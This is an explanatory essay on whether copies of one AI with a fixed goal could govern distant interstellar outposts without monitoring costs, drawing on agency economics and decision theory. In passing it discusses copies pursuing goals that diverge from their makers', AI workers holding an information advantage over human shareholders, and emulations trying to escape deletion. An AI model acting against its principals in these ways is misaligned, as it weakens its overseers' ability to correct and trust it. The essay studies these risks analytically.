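# Do goal-identical AI copies eliminate governance costs across vast distances?

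## What are governance costs, and why does distance raise them?

Governance costs are what an organisation spends on getting its parts to work together, plus what it loses when they don't. They include auditors' fees and the money wasted when two branches each buy a machine they could have shared because neither told the other. These costs tend to rise with distance because messages take longer, inspectors visit less often, and local staff know things that nobody at headquarters knows.

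Settling space would make the problem much worse. A message to an outpost around another star would take years to arrive, so the outpost could not ask for instructions about anything urgent. Some writers on the long-term future conclude that nobody could govern a civilisation of that size. Others suggest running every outpost with copies of one AI that has one fixed goal, so that those in charge there want the same things as those who sent them. Whether this would work depends on where governance costs come from, and economists who study ordinary firms have explained much of this.

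### Delegation and agency costs

People who cannot do everything themselves delegate tasks, along with some authority to decide how to do them. Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who takes it on the agent. Most later work starts from Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), which argues that if both parties pursue their own interests, there is good reason to expect that the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. Jensen and Meckling focused on the manager of a company and its stockholders, but they thought the problem arose in every cooperative effort.

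They divided the resulting agency costs into three parts:

- Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and restraining the agent. Jensen and Meckling used the word broadly, so that it takes in budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as inspection.
- Bonding costs are what the agent spends on guaranteeing good conduct, or on guaranteeing compensation if the conduct turns out bad.
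- Residual loss is what the principal still loses because, even with sensible monitoring and bonding in place, the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would serve the principal best.

Some residual loss is normal even in a well-run organisation. Suppose a dishonest manager steals £200 a year from a trading post, and an inspector paid £50 a year would cut the theft to £80. Hiring the inspector lowers the total cost from £200 to £130. A second inspector on the same pay would cut the theft only to £60, raising the total to £160. A sensible owner therefore hires one inspector and accepts the remaining £80 of theft.

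All three parts appeared at Port Nelson, later York Fort, a fur-trading station of the Hudson's Bay Company, which a committee in London ran from 1670. In *Covenant Servants*, Stephen (2009) traced the Company's dealings with its men through their letters and contracts. The Committee relied on gossip for monitoring. In the years around 1690, men returning from the post brought complaints about its governor, George Geyer. Bonding took the form of an oath. On Christmas Eve 1718, every man at York swore not to trade on his own account, agreeing that if he did, he would lose the wages due to him and pay for any damage. Later contracts had heavier penalties. John Agnew, a surgeon who signed on in 1776 at £40 a year, agreed to forfeit £80 for each breach on top of his wages and damages.

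The residual loss was a great quantity of beaver fur that, according to the complaints, Geyer had hidden to ship home for himself. The Committee wrote to him that it had "overlook't all". The French had taken the Company's posts on James Bay in 1686, and the Committee needed an experienced man at Port Nelson more than it needed the furs. It later paid him a gratuity of £100 a year from 1690 to 1692.

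Taken literally, residual loss might also include the mistakes of an agent who had exactly the principal's goals but was badly informed. But Jensen and Meckling trace the divergence to two parties with separate interests, and it is clearer to keep "agency costs" for losses from conflicting goals and to treat honest mistakes as another kind of governance cost.

### What distance did to two trading companies

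The East India Company, which held the English monopoly on trade with Asia from 1600, had more trouble controlling its employees than the fur traders did. Its captains and merchants worked as much as 6,000 miles from London, or six to eight months by ship. Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, reconstructed 4,572 of the Company's voyages from logs, ledgers and letters. Years could pass between a report of misconduct and any punishment. The directors also relied for market news on the employees they were trying to judge, so they could not easily tell whether poor results were due to a bad year or a dishonest captain. Many captains ignored orders to sail home and used the Company's ships to carry goods between Asian ports for private profit.

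Erikson and Bearman show that the captains' private voyages connected markets that had been largely separate, and that the Company's later dominance rested on the network they created. Counting every private voyage as a loss would therefore overstate the damage.

The two companies chose different remedies. The East India Company in effect paid its employees by letting them trade for themselves. Hejeebu's *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* (2005) found that private trade and the threat of dismissal made the company's contracts work, while salaries and bonds posted before employment did little. A man getting rich from private trade had a great deal to lose if he was dismissed. The Hudson's Bay Company banned private trade and, according to a University of Oxford case study, gave the chief factors who ran its posts generous yearly rewards, partly to keep them from it. *Agency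 Problems in Early Chartered Companies* (1990) disputes, for the Hudson's Bay Company, historians' claim that slow communication left chartered companies unable to control their managers. It argues that the directors understood the problem and used employment contracts, control systems and a suitable social structure against it. Such measures reduced the problem but did not end it, as Geyer's beaver shows.

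Distance also gave the men bargaining power. The Company's contracts came up for renewal once a year, around the arrival of the supply ship, and a governor who was short of men could not get more until the next ship came. Stephen reports that in 1705 eighteen men agreed to stay on at Albany, another Company post. None accepted less than £24 a year, more than twice most labourers' starting wage.

Some of the costs at Albany came from slow news rather than self-interest. Britain and France made peace in 1713, but the news reached the post only in 1714. The day it arrived, the governor, Anthony Beale, wrote to London that he was sending 28 men home. Until then he had been keeping up a garrison for a war that was over. Beale wanted what the Committee wanted, and he acted as soon as he could. The Committee would have paid the same needless wages if it had been at Albany itself, because it would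 have heard of the peace no sooner.

### From oceans to light-years

A light-year is the distance light travels in a year. No message travels faster than light, so a message to a star takes at least as many years as the star is light-years away. This minimum is the light delay, and better engineering cannot shorten it. The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light-years away, so a question and its answer take at least 8.4 years. A message across the Milky Way would take at least about 100,000 years, many times the length of recorded history. A message to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would take at least 2.5 million years.

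Torres, a writer on existential risk, drew a bleak conclusion from such figures in a 2018 article in the journal *Futures*, and summarised it in Nautilus. Torres argues that as people spread to different worlds, evolution and technology would turn them into different species with different cultures. They would understand and trust each other less, and each would see the others' defences as preparations for attack. On Earth, the usual remedy is a government with a monopoly on force, which Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan. But a government has to respond in time to be effective, and Torres compares an interstellar one to police who arrive three weeks after a robbery. Gliese 581 is a relatively close star, about 20 light-years away. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would still take about eighty years to reach it, and news of its safe arrival would reach Earth about a century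 after launch. Torres thinks deterrence would fail too, because with billions of possible attackers, the victim could not tell whom to retaliate against.

*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, sets out the argument that peace in space requires some kind of interstellar Leviathan, that nobody can build one, and that settling space therefore leaves us unable to rule out a catastrophic war. This doesn't show that such a war is likely. The post also questions whether settling space would make war more likely at all. Hobbes's trap applies only to rivals who compete for the same resources and can reach each other, and colonies 200 light-years apart might have no reason to care what the others are doing.

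Torres credits Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies* (2020), then still unpublished, as the inspiration for the article, so the two are not independent sources for the same view, though they are often cited together. They also concern different distances. Cody Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, reads Deudney as arguing that geography would make a single government over colonies in the Solar System impossible, their populations would drift apart, and conflict would follow. Deudney seems to regard settling other stars as infeasible on any timescale worth discussing.

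Within the Solar System, light delay is a weak reason for pessimism about governance. *Brightening the Skies* (Crawford, 2022) argues this against Deudney using his own idea of "effective distance", the time it takes to communicate between two points. A message needs at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto, whereas one from New Hampshire to Georgia in 1787 might have taken weeks, and the American states still formed a federal government. This argument doesn't resolve Deudney's doubts about whether human institutions are capable of the task. It also doesn't extend to even the nearest star beyond the Sun, which a message would take more than four years to reach.

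*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, argues that delays of years or decades are comparable to those of ancient empires, especially if people come to live much longer, and that only delays of millennia or more have some of the consequences Torres describes. The comparison is not very reassuring, because the one-way delay to the nearest star is six to eight times what the East India Company faced, and the Company's captains already acted largely as they wished.

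The same reply also argues that Hobbes's picture of violence fits creatures shaped by natural selection, and that minds that reproduce by digital copying need not inherit aggression or favouritism towards kin. But it accepts that the goals and ideologies of such minds could still diverge and give them reasons for conflict. The proposal to use copies of one AI is an attempt to prevent that divergence.

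### Which costs the copies address

Goal-identical copies are AI systems that are made from one original and rank possible states of the world in the same order. Given a choice between two futures for a galaxy, any two copies will prefer the same one. They may have different knowledge and hardware, and they may be far apart.

If governance costs grow faster than territory, each added star system yields less than the last, so a larger civilisation gets less out of each unit of matter and energy. If copies remove most of those costs, growth does not lower efficiency in this way and may even raise it, since a discovery made at one outpost can be used at all the others.

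The case that goal-identical copies eliminate governance costs is strongest for agency costs, which by definition come from conflicting goals. Other sources of governance costs include limited computation and divergence over time. Even a planner with all the facts may be unable to work out the best plan, and Jensen and Meckling cite Herbert Simon's work of the 1950s, which counted search and calculation among the costs of making a choice. Torres expects human colonies to diverge over time, and machines that learn or suffer damage could diverge too.

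| Source of the cost | Example | What identical goals do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting goals | Geyer hides beaver to sell for himself | Remove it, provided the goals really are identical |
| Dispersed information | A governor on the Bay cannot see contracts held in London | Remove the motive to mislead, but the facts still have to travel |
| Delay | Albany keeps a wartime garrison after the peace | Nothing |
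| Limited computation | Nobody can work out the best cargo, crew and route for every post at once | Nothing directly |
| Failure to stay identical | Outposts that began alike come to want different things | Nothing: this is the cost of keeping the goals identical |

Real events seldom involve only one source of governance cost. In 1682 John Nixon, then governor at Albany, complained to London that his men "pretend their tymes are out" and that he could not check, because nobody had told him how long they had signed on for. Stephen notes that the men used this to make sudden wage demands, which he usually had to meet. If the men had shared the Company's goals, Nixon could have asked them when their contracts ended, and the missing paperwork would have mattered little. He also complained that London kept ordering men home without sending replacements, and even perfectly loyal men could not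 have told him what the next ship would bring.

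## Why would identical goals remove the need for monitoring and enforcement?

The Hudson's Bay Company demanded oaths and threatened fines because its men stood to gain by breaking its rules. Copies of one AI with one goal would have nothing to gain. Several writers have argued along these lines since 2010, and their reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. Organisations monitor their members and enforce rules because members sometimes gain by acting against the organisation's goal.
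2. By copying a single original, developers could make any number of AI systems that all have one goal.
3. A member that has the organisation's goal, and no other, gains nothing by acting against it.
4. So an organisation of such copies needs no monitoring or enforcement among its members.
5. Conflicting goals, and the effort of containing them, are the main reason organisations become less efficient as they grow and spread out.
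6. So an organisation of copies can grow to any size, over any distance, with little loss of efficiency.

A simple inequality shows why distance stops mattering in the first four steps. Suppose a man gains *g* by breaking a rule, his employer has a chance *p* of catching him, and the penalty is *F*. Conscience aside, he obeys only if

*pF* ≥ *g*.

If a private deal would have earned the surgeon John Agnew £20, his £80 penalty would have deterred him on its own only if the Company caught at least one such deal in four. Distance weakens deterrence because inspectors come less often, which lowers the chance of detection, *p*, and because a late penalty deters less, as if the penalty, *F*, were smaller.

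If a copy has the organisation's goal, *g* is zero or negative because cheating would set back that goal. The inequality then holds without inspection or penalties, however far away the inspectors are.

The same reasoning applies to information. Suppose a pump costs 10 to make, and one outpost values it at 100 and another at 40. A profit-seeking seller who cannot tell the buyers apart does best to charge 100, which earns a profit of 90 on one pump. Charging 40 would sell two pumps but earn only 60. The second outpost therefore goes without a pump that is worth 30 more to it than the pump costs to make. Asking the buyers what they would pay doesn't help, since both would name a low figure. Copies with the same goal could ask each other and believe the answers.

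Copies with identical goals would still need checks for honest mistakes. Inspectors find cracked pipes and wrong sums as well as disloyalty, and a loyal copy can get a sum wrong. The fourth step therefore holds only for checks against disloyalty.

### From copied brains to a whole economy

Shulman (2010), the earliest of these writers, discussed emulations in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. Emulations are software models of particular human brains, accurate enough to do the same work. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

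Shulman expected competition to favour superorganisms. If anyone can copy a skilled worker, copies multiply until wages barely cover the cost of the computers they run on. Then even a modest advantage in productivity lets one lineage outbid the rest for hardware. Superorganisms would have a large advantage because their members don't object to deletion, whereas emulations who cared about their own survival would try to escape. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete it afterwards. Shulman thought this might raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

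In one of his examples, a firm that spends heavily on training a better emulation needs to limit the number of copies, or wages will fall too low for it to recover the expense. An ordinary firm would need patents and courts to stop unlicensed copying, but the members of a superorganism would refrain from it voluntarily.

Shulman still relied on some checks. Before making copies, the firm would test the original's loyalties exhaustively, using staged situations and direct inspection of its software. Because every copy starts work in the same state as the saved emulation, the firm could assess all of them at that moment with one test, whereas an employer hiring a million people would have to judge each person's character separately. To keep the test valid, each copy would be replaced with a fresh one after a short time.

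In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compared the members of a superorganism to the cells of a body. He expected them to avoid office politics as well as theft, and so to need less supervision and fewer rules. He added that members need not be copies of one original, as long as all of them are fully committed to a common goal. Building such a group takes only a partial solution to the control problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The makers must be able to give many agents the same goal, but not necessarily any goal they choose.

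This makes a superorganism easier to build, but it also means that one agency cost can survive, the conflict between the makers and the copies they delegate to. A million copies might cooperate perfectly on a goal that differs slightly from what their makers wanted.

Dai (2019) made the broadest claim, in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can. Many industries would be more efficient with fewer, larger firms, but companies stop growing at a certain size because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. According to Dai, a company would avoid almost all of these internal costs if its workers were all AGIs that tried to do what the chief executive wanted.

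Besides theft and idleness, Dai's list of costs includes auditing and costly signalling, where people spend money or years proving they are trustworthy. It also includes the "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, so they offer a low price for all of them and the owners of good cars leave the market. Dai also counted situations where everyone acts sensibly by their own standards and all end up worse off. Judging by efficiency alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not run an entire economy.

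Unlike goal-identical copies, Dai's workers don't need a complete goal of their own, because they can do whatever one particular person wants and ask when they are unsure. An AI at an outpost around another star would wait years for an answer, so it needs the complete goal from the start.

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) describes a scenario in which copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. Patel was only 25% sure that real AI firms would work roughly as he described. He includes both conflicting aims and poor judgement about what matters most in the principal–agent problem. Copies would at least share their judgement, good or bad, but that advantage comes from being copies rather than from having the same goal.

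Patel still didn't think one firm was bound to take over everything. He argued that a firm's internal plans can lose touch with reality, and that profits and losses correct them. In a footnote, he also predicted that one agency problem would get worse, because the AI workers would know everything about the firm and the human shareholders would know roughly nothing. Bostrom's partial solution doesn't resolve this conflict between the copies and the people they are supposed to serve.

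### Colonies that never hear from each other

In a 2012 blog post, Shulman applied the argument to space colonisation. He imagined two civilisations racing to settle the universe, one interested only in spreading as fast as possible and the other hoping eventually to fill its star systems with happy lives. Any probe that could found a colony must already carry an AI and enormous stores of data, so instructions about what to do after the race would add almost nothing to its load. Shulman suggested a loss of speed of about one part in a trillion, which would leave the second civilisation a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. The instructions also need not mutate as genes do, because computers can compare several stored copies and correct any errors.

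A civilisation spread over many galaxies could not keep its distant parts in touch with each other, but *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that it would not have to. If each expedition sets out with stable values, each colony can stay true to the original values without hearing from anyone. Colonies that met later might have developed different methods of pursuing their goal, but algorithms agreed in advance could settle the differences. The paper claims that such stability is feasible and mostly leaves aside how likely it is.

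Colonies that share a goal can still coordinate badly. Suppose two of them are ten light-years apart and each sends a ship to the same empty star before news of the other's launch can arrive. One ship is wasted, but neither colony has cheated, so an inspector would have found nothing to punish. Under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, a system that shares an institution's goal may make mistakes like this, but it never acts in order to undermine the institution. Their argument is therefore good evidence that colonies with stable values could do without enforcement, but it provides little evidence about how much they would lose through such mistakes.

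### Which limits on size would disappear

The most doubtful step in the argument is the fifth, that conflicting goals are the main thing holding large organisations back. Economists have proposed several limits on the growth of firms, and identical goals would weaken some more than others.

In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1978), Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz assumed that workers shirk unless someone supervises them. Supervisors shirk too, so they need supervisors of their own, and so on up the firm. This may limit the firm's size if workers can tell when someone is checking on them, but if they can't, the firm can keep growing. In both cases, workers need supervision only because they would rather not work, so copies that want the work done would need none.

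Oliver Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) describes a cost that is harder to avoid. In his model, each layer of a hierarchy carries out only a fraction *a* of what the layer above intended, so after *n* layers only *aⁿ* of the original intention is carried out. If each layer carries out nine-tenths of its orders, five layers carry out 0.9⁵, or 59%. If every manager also has ten subordinates, adding a layer multiplies the staff by ten but the useful work by only nine. Output per person falls with each layer, until adding another costs more than it brings in.

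Williamson traced part of this loss to the distortion that creeps in whenever people pass a message along a chain. Conflicting goals make the loss worse, but it would exist without them. To separate the two, let *w* be the fraction of orders that survives unwilling subordinates and *m* the fraction that survives garbled or outdated messages, so that *a* = *wm*. Identical goals raise *w* to 1 and leave *m* where it was. How much this helps depends on which kind of loss was larger to begin with, as some invented figures show:

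| Main source of loss at each layer | *w* | *m* | Carried out after five layers, people | Carried out after five layers, copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwillingness | 0.91 | 0.99 | 59% | 95% |
| Both equally | 0.95 | 0.95 | 60% | 77% |
| Garbled or outdated orders | 0.99 | 0.91 | 59% | 62% |

Even the middle case would allow a much larger organisation. Ten layers of copies would carry out the same 60% as five layers of people, and with ten subordinates to each manager, five extra layers would multiply the staff by 100,000. There would still be a limit, and in the bottom row copies hardly raise it.

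Copies might also misunderstand each other less often, because they use the same concepts and a copy that received a muddled order could ask itself what it would have meant by it. Patel expects AI workers to exchange their internal representations directly and so avoid nearly all miscommunication. Clearer messages would not prevent delays, though, so Albany would have learned no sooner that the war was over and its orders were outdated.

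### Hanson's reply and Dai's doubts

The economist Robin Hanson answered Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011). He agreed that creatures with the same values can coordinate better, "but perhaps not by much", and wrote that even perfectly matched values are consistent with quite poor coordination. He also observed that evolution and human institutions produce closely shared values in small units, such as a single brain or a team, and much less in species and nations. He took this as a sign that sharing values becomes harder on a large scale.

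This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither evolution nor any nation has been able to copy a finished mind. The case for superorganisms is that copying makes it easy to share values. Hanson's explanation of the pattern is a bigger problem for that case. When the parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and correcting those changes could take a lot of resources.

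Hanson's other objection was that property rights, contracts and trade already secure most of the gains Shulman hoped for. An emulation could agree, before it was created, that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer time. Its employer could then shrink the workforce almost as freely as a superorganism could. A world with several lineages of emulations would need property law anyway to stop them stealing from each other, and extending it to copies within a lineage would add little cost. Hanson expected copies to make organisations somewhat larger, but saw no reason for them to take over a whole civilisation. He also thought relying on one copied mind would slow innovation.

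Distance weakens the objection about contracts and strengthens Hanson's point about poor coordination. Contracts need someone to enforce them, and a court 20 light-years away hears of every breach at least 20 years late. Contracts between stars are therefore a poor substitute for shared goals, which makes shared goals more valuable. But shared goals also achieve less by themselves, because the further apart two outposts are, the less each knows about what the other is doing now.

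Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar objection in the comments on Dai's 2019 post. He found the argument compelling for AGIs that try to do what a particular person wants, but not for an economy of separate AI services, each built for its own task, because their aims could conflict as people's do. He also said that shared goals would not remove the work of passing information around. At large companies, he had struggled because the company's plan, so far as it had one, was too large and complicated for him to understand, not because he disagreed with its aims. Perfectly loyal workers might face the same difficulty, since explaining the whole plan to each of them could take more effort than it was worth.

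Dai answered with an idea of Hanson's own. A company can run its divisions as separate firms, with a chief executive who looks for the rare occasions when coordinating them would help. If everyone shares the same goals, merging firms this way should do no harm, because the divisions can carry on as before. It should also bring some gains, because they can charge each other what things cost instead of a monopoly price. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Williamson had asked why real companies cannot do this and grow forever. Much of his answer rested on two problems that identical goals would remove: a chief executive cannot credibly promise to interfere only when it helps, and division managers have their own reasons to misuse what the company entrusts to them.

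Shah worried that divisions without competitors would lose a useful test of their quality. Dai thought separate accounts for each division could provide one. By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest cost companies more than the communication problems he had raised. Dai still had doubts because Hanson had remarked that coordination can be poor even when values match. Dai looked for an explanation from Hanson of what else coordination depends on, found none, and asked him but got no answer. Neither Dai nor Shah had measurements. The view that conflict is the larger cost rested mainly on lists of familiar corporate failings, and nobody in the exchange worked out how the costs of conflict and communication compare when a message takes ten years.

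Dai distinguished emulations of human brains from designed AGIs, which Hanson's reply treats together. A superorganism of emulations can give each task to copies of whoever does it best, but it then contains many different people who want different things, and if it copies one person for everything, it does many tasks badly. Copies of a designed AGI could each specialise and probably still keep the same values. The case for identical goals is therefore stronger for designed systems than for the copied brains that Shulman began with.

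Distant outposts would have to work much like the company divisions Dai described, whatever their goals, because their founders could seldom step in. If an outpost shares its founders' goal, the founders don't need to fear what it will do with that freedom or spend resources guarding against it. But they still couldn't warn it in time that another ship was already heading to the same star.

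## What must copies share for conflict between them to disappear?

Suppose a developer builds an AI that wants to control as many star systems as possible, copies it, and sends the two copies to different outposts. Their programs are identical, but if an empty star system lies halfway between them, each copy wants it for itself. If the original had wanted its copies, taken together, to control as many systems as possible, neither copy would mind which of them took the empty one.

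Philosophers call a goal agent-neutral if its content is the same whoever holds it, and agent-relative if it refers back to its holder. "My own survival" is agent-relative, because "my" refers to a different machine in each copy. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) compares copies with such goals to two nationalists who live in different countries and both believe "my country right or wrong", which could lead them to fight each other.

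Replacing the pronoun with a name exposes the problem. A commenter in *Outlawing anthropics*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests imagining a number tattooed on each copy and restating the goal in terms of the numbers. Copy 7 then wants systems for copy 7, and copy 8 wants them for copy 8. This matters even if the copies aren't wholly selfish. Suppose each counts a system of its own as 1 and another copy's as 0.9. It would rather hold ten systems itself than let the other hold eleven, because 10 is more than 9.9. The gain from breaking a rule is then small but no longer zero, so inspectors are needed again.

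*AGI and Lock-in* points out that copies of human brains could come into conflict from the start, because each would pursue its own happiness. It suggests changing the copies so that they care more wholeheartedly about the main goal, or making up for their failings with strong institutional control. But institutional control requires monitoring and enforcement, the costs that copying was supposed to remove.

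### Goals that refer to here and now

Copies with the same goal can conflict as easily over the word "here" in that goal as over the word "my". Suppose the goal halves the value of anything for every ten light-years between it and the copy holding the goal. A shipment of fuel could produce 100 units of value at one outpost or 150 at another ten light-years away, before this discount. The copy at the first outpost counts these as 100 and 75, and the copy at the second counts them as 50 and 150, so each wants the fuel for its own outpost. They would agree if the goal measured distance from Earth instead.

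If a copy's goals refer to "now", they can conflict with the goals of its later self, or of a copy that wakes up at the outpost years after launch. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the example of hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe human impatience. Suppose an AI divides the value of a harvest by one plus the number of years until it arrives. It can have a harvest of 100 in year 10 or one of 150 in year 12. At launch these are worth 9.1 and 11.5 to it, so it plans to wait. In year 10 they are worth 100 and 50, so it abandons its plan and harvests at once.

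Exponential discounting, one remedy given on LessWrong, reduces value by the same percentage for each year of delay. At 10% a year, the later harvest is always worth about a fifth more than the earlier one, so the plan doesn't change. The same remedy doesn't work for distance, because the gap between the harvests is two years from any date, but a star can be close to one copy and far from another.

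Copies whose goals contain no "my", "here" or "now" can still conflict if they share only a ranking of outcomes. Suppose two copies both prefer to have more systems settled, and must choose between 40 systems for certain and a coin toss for 100 or none. A copy that values each system equally prefers the toss, which yields 50 on average. A copy that values the square root of the number settled prefers the 40, because √40 is about 6.3 and the toss averages 5. To avoid conflict, copies must also agree on how much better one outcome is than another. Copies newly made from the same original would normally agree on this.

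### Copies loyal to one distant person

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai describes AI workers that all try to do what one chief executive wants. The goal "do what my principal wants" is agent-relative, so it unites the workers only because they have the same principal. If each copy served a different owner, the copies would inherit the conflicts between their owners.

Suppose the chief executive is on Earth, has outposts 4.2 and 20 light-years away, and changes her mind about what they should build. If each copy's goal is to carry out the last order it received, the two outposts will pursue different ends for almost 16 years, because "the last order I received" refers to a different order at each outpost. If the goal is to do what she wants now, the copies share a goal, but neither can find out what she wants now. The distant outpost would wait 40 years for an answer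 to a question, and she might have died by then.

The copies would therefore have to predict her wishes. A comment on Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposes that an AI do what its creator would want it to do, a rule another commenter called "pass the buck" decision theory. The AI works out which response its creator would have listed for its situation, given enough time and computing power to list the best response to every possible situation, and then gives that response.

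For an institution with a very complicated goal, *AGI and Lock-in* tentatively favours using central interpreters, as far as the speed of light allows, over giving every system the goal itself. Supervisors would check whether each system has accurate beliefs about what the interpreters would say and intends to follow them. A system in an unfamiliar situation would ask for clarification. Where the goal was unclear, the interpreters could make a ruling that everyone would follow.

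These advantages depend on answers arriving in time. At 20 light-years, checking a copy's prediction against the interpreters' actual answer takes 40 years, and a ruling reaches different outposts in different decades. Meanwhile, two perfectly loyal copies with letters of different ages could make different predictions and undo each other's work. This could do as much damage as disloyalty, though it would not be an agency cost because the mistakes would be honest.

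The founders could prevent some of this by telling the copies to follow the chief executive's wishes at launch, perhaps with an emulation of her at each outpost to consult. Every copy would then have the same fixed reference point, but a living person could no longer correct the copies when they got something wrong, which is the main attraction of Dai's version.

### Ten people and a coin

Even people who share an agent-neutral goal can defeat it by the way they make decisions. Psy-Kosh, a LessWrong commenter, showed this by taking a puzzle about copied minds and replacing the copies with ordinary people, to show that the difficulty does not come from copying.

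As *Has anyone solved Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* restates it, ten people who care about the same charity go into separate rooms. The organiser tosses a fair coin. On heads, one person at random becomes a "decider"; on tails, nine do. Each person learns only whether they are a decider, and each decider must then say yes or no. The donation depends on the coin and on their answers:

| Deciders' answers | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
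|---|---|---|
| All say yes | $100 | $1,000 |
| All say no | $700 | $700 |
| They disagree | Cannot happen | $0 |

If the ten could agree on an answer beforehand, they should all promise to say no, because saying no would be worth $700, while saying yes would be worth ½ × $100 + ½ × $1,000 = $550 on average.

Then one of them learns that she is a decider. The chance of this was 1 in 10 on heads and 9 in 10 on tails, so by the ordinary rules of probability she should now be 90% sure of tails. Saying yes now seems to be worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $910, while saying no is still worth $700, so she says yes. Every other decider reasons the same way, and over many rounds the charity gets an average of $550 instead of $700, even though everyone is honest, wants the same thing and has the odds of the coin right.

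This is a problem for Dai's 2019 argument, which listed inefficient equilibria, in which nobody can do better by changing course alone, among the costs that come from differences in values. In Psy-Kosh's problem, everyone saying "yes" is an inefficient equilibrium among people with the same values. If a decider expects the others to say "yes", switching to "no" lowers the donation she expects from $910 to $70, because if the coin lands tails, a single "no" leaves the charity with nothing.

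Several commenters tried to find the mistake in the $910. One suggestion was that on tails, each of the nine deciders credits herself with the whole donation. If each counts only her share, saying yes is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1,000/9 = $110 and saying no is worth 0.1 × 700 + 0.9 × 700/9 = $140. Saying no is better by the same ratio as in the original plan, because dividing by nine cancels the extra weight that tails gained when she learned she was a decider.

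She may still have been right to be 90% sure of tails. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a LessWrong post on related problems, argues that a way of updating beliefs can be justified even if it leads to poor choices when combined with a particular decision theory. A decider who could bet privately on the coin should use the 90%. The loss comes from using it as if she alone controlled a donation that also depends on eight others.

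### Choosing for the whole group

Dai's updateless decision theory, first set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, treats an agent as a program that takes in everything the agent remembers and observes and outputs a decision. To choose, the agent works out how the world would go if the program gave a certain output wherever it received that input, without updating its initial probabilities. In Psy-Kosh's problem, the input "you are a decider" occurs once on heads and nine times on tails, and the program gives the same output each time. Saying yes is therefore worth $550 and saying no is worth $700, as in the original plan.

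Armstrong's anthropic decision theory reaches the same conclusion by different reasoning. He defines a "linking" as a restriction on the decisions two agents could jointly reach, and calls it self-confirming if it comes true whenever both believe it. Identical copies who believe they will decide alike do decide alike. If they believed they would decide differently, they would all reason from that belief in the same way and still decide alike, so the belief would be false. An agent following Armstrong's theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. It then chooses the best option given that linking, using the probabilities an outsider would assign. The deciders therefore say no, because they assign even odds to the coin and know they will all give the same answer.

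Either theory restores agreement, but only if everyone uses it. Suppose nine of the ten people would say no, and the tenth, who assumes the others reason as she does, updates and would say yes. On heads, the average donation is $640. On tails, she is usually one of the deciders and her yes reduces the donation to zero, so the average is only $70. The charity therefore gets $355 on average, much less than the $550 it would get if all ten made her mistake. For a group of outposts, a change to the way copies make decisions could likewise do more harm if it reached only some of them than if it led them all to make the same mistake.

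Small differences in what the copies value do less damage. In one of Armstrong's examples, a coin toss produces one copy on heads and two on tails, and no copy knows which happened. Each can buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails, and all profits go to a common cause. At a price of *x* pounds, a policy of buying is worth

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

so the copies should buy if the price is below about 67p. Armstrong then gives each copy a 50% chance of valuing a coupon at 5p more than the others might. The copies can still count on deciding alike if the price is below 67p or above 72p, and only between those prices does the linking fail. Larger differences would be harder to handle, because the agents might disagree about who should get most of the gains, and they would have to bargain.

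### The price of a common plan

Copies sometimes need to do different things. Suppose two outposts can each send a ship to star A or star B, and a second ship to the same star is worthless. If each copy assumes the other will make the same choice, A and B look equally bad. Dai later revised his theory so that the agent first chooses a complete plan, which specifies what to do on every possible input, and then carries out its own part. "Outpost 1 goes to A and outpost 2 goes to B" is such a plan. The reverse plan would work equally well, so the copies also need the same tie-breaking rule, such as choosing whichever plan comes first in an agreed list.

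The number of plans grows exponentially with the number of possible observations. If there are two possible actions, ten possible observations give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, plans, and 100 give about 10³⁰. A copy that takes one yes-or-no reading a day could have any of 1,024 records after ten days, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ plans for responding to those records, a number with 309 digits.

Clever methods can avoid checking every plan, but they help only to a limited extent. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which a single player forgets some of what she knew. The mathematics also covers teams, because a player who has forgotten an observation is in the same position as a teammate who never heard about it. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore includes teams with limited communication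 among these games.

The 2023 paper proves that finding the best plan from the start is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Even finding a plan guaranteed to be close to the best is hard.

The same paper also considers players who update as Psy-Kosh's decider does and count only what their own action causes. Finding a stable strategy for them is a problem in a class called CLS, which computer scientists generally believe to be easier. No small adjustment improves a stable strategy, and universal yes is one example. Copies can save computation by accepting such a strategy, but it may be much worse than the best plan.

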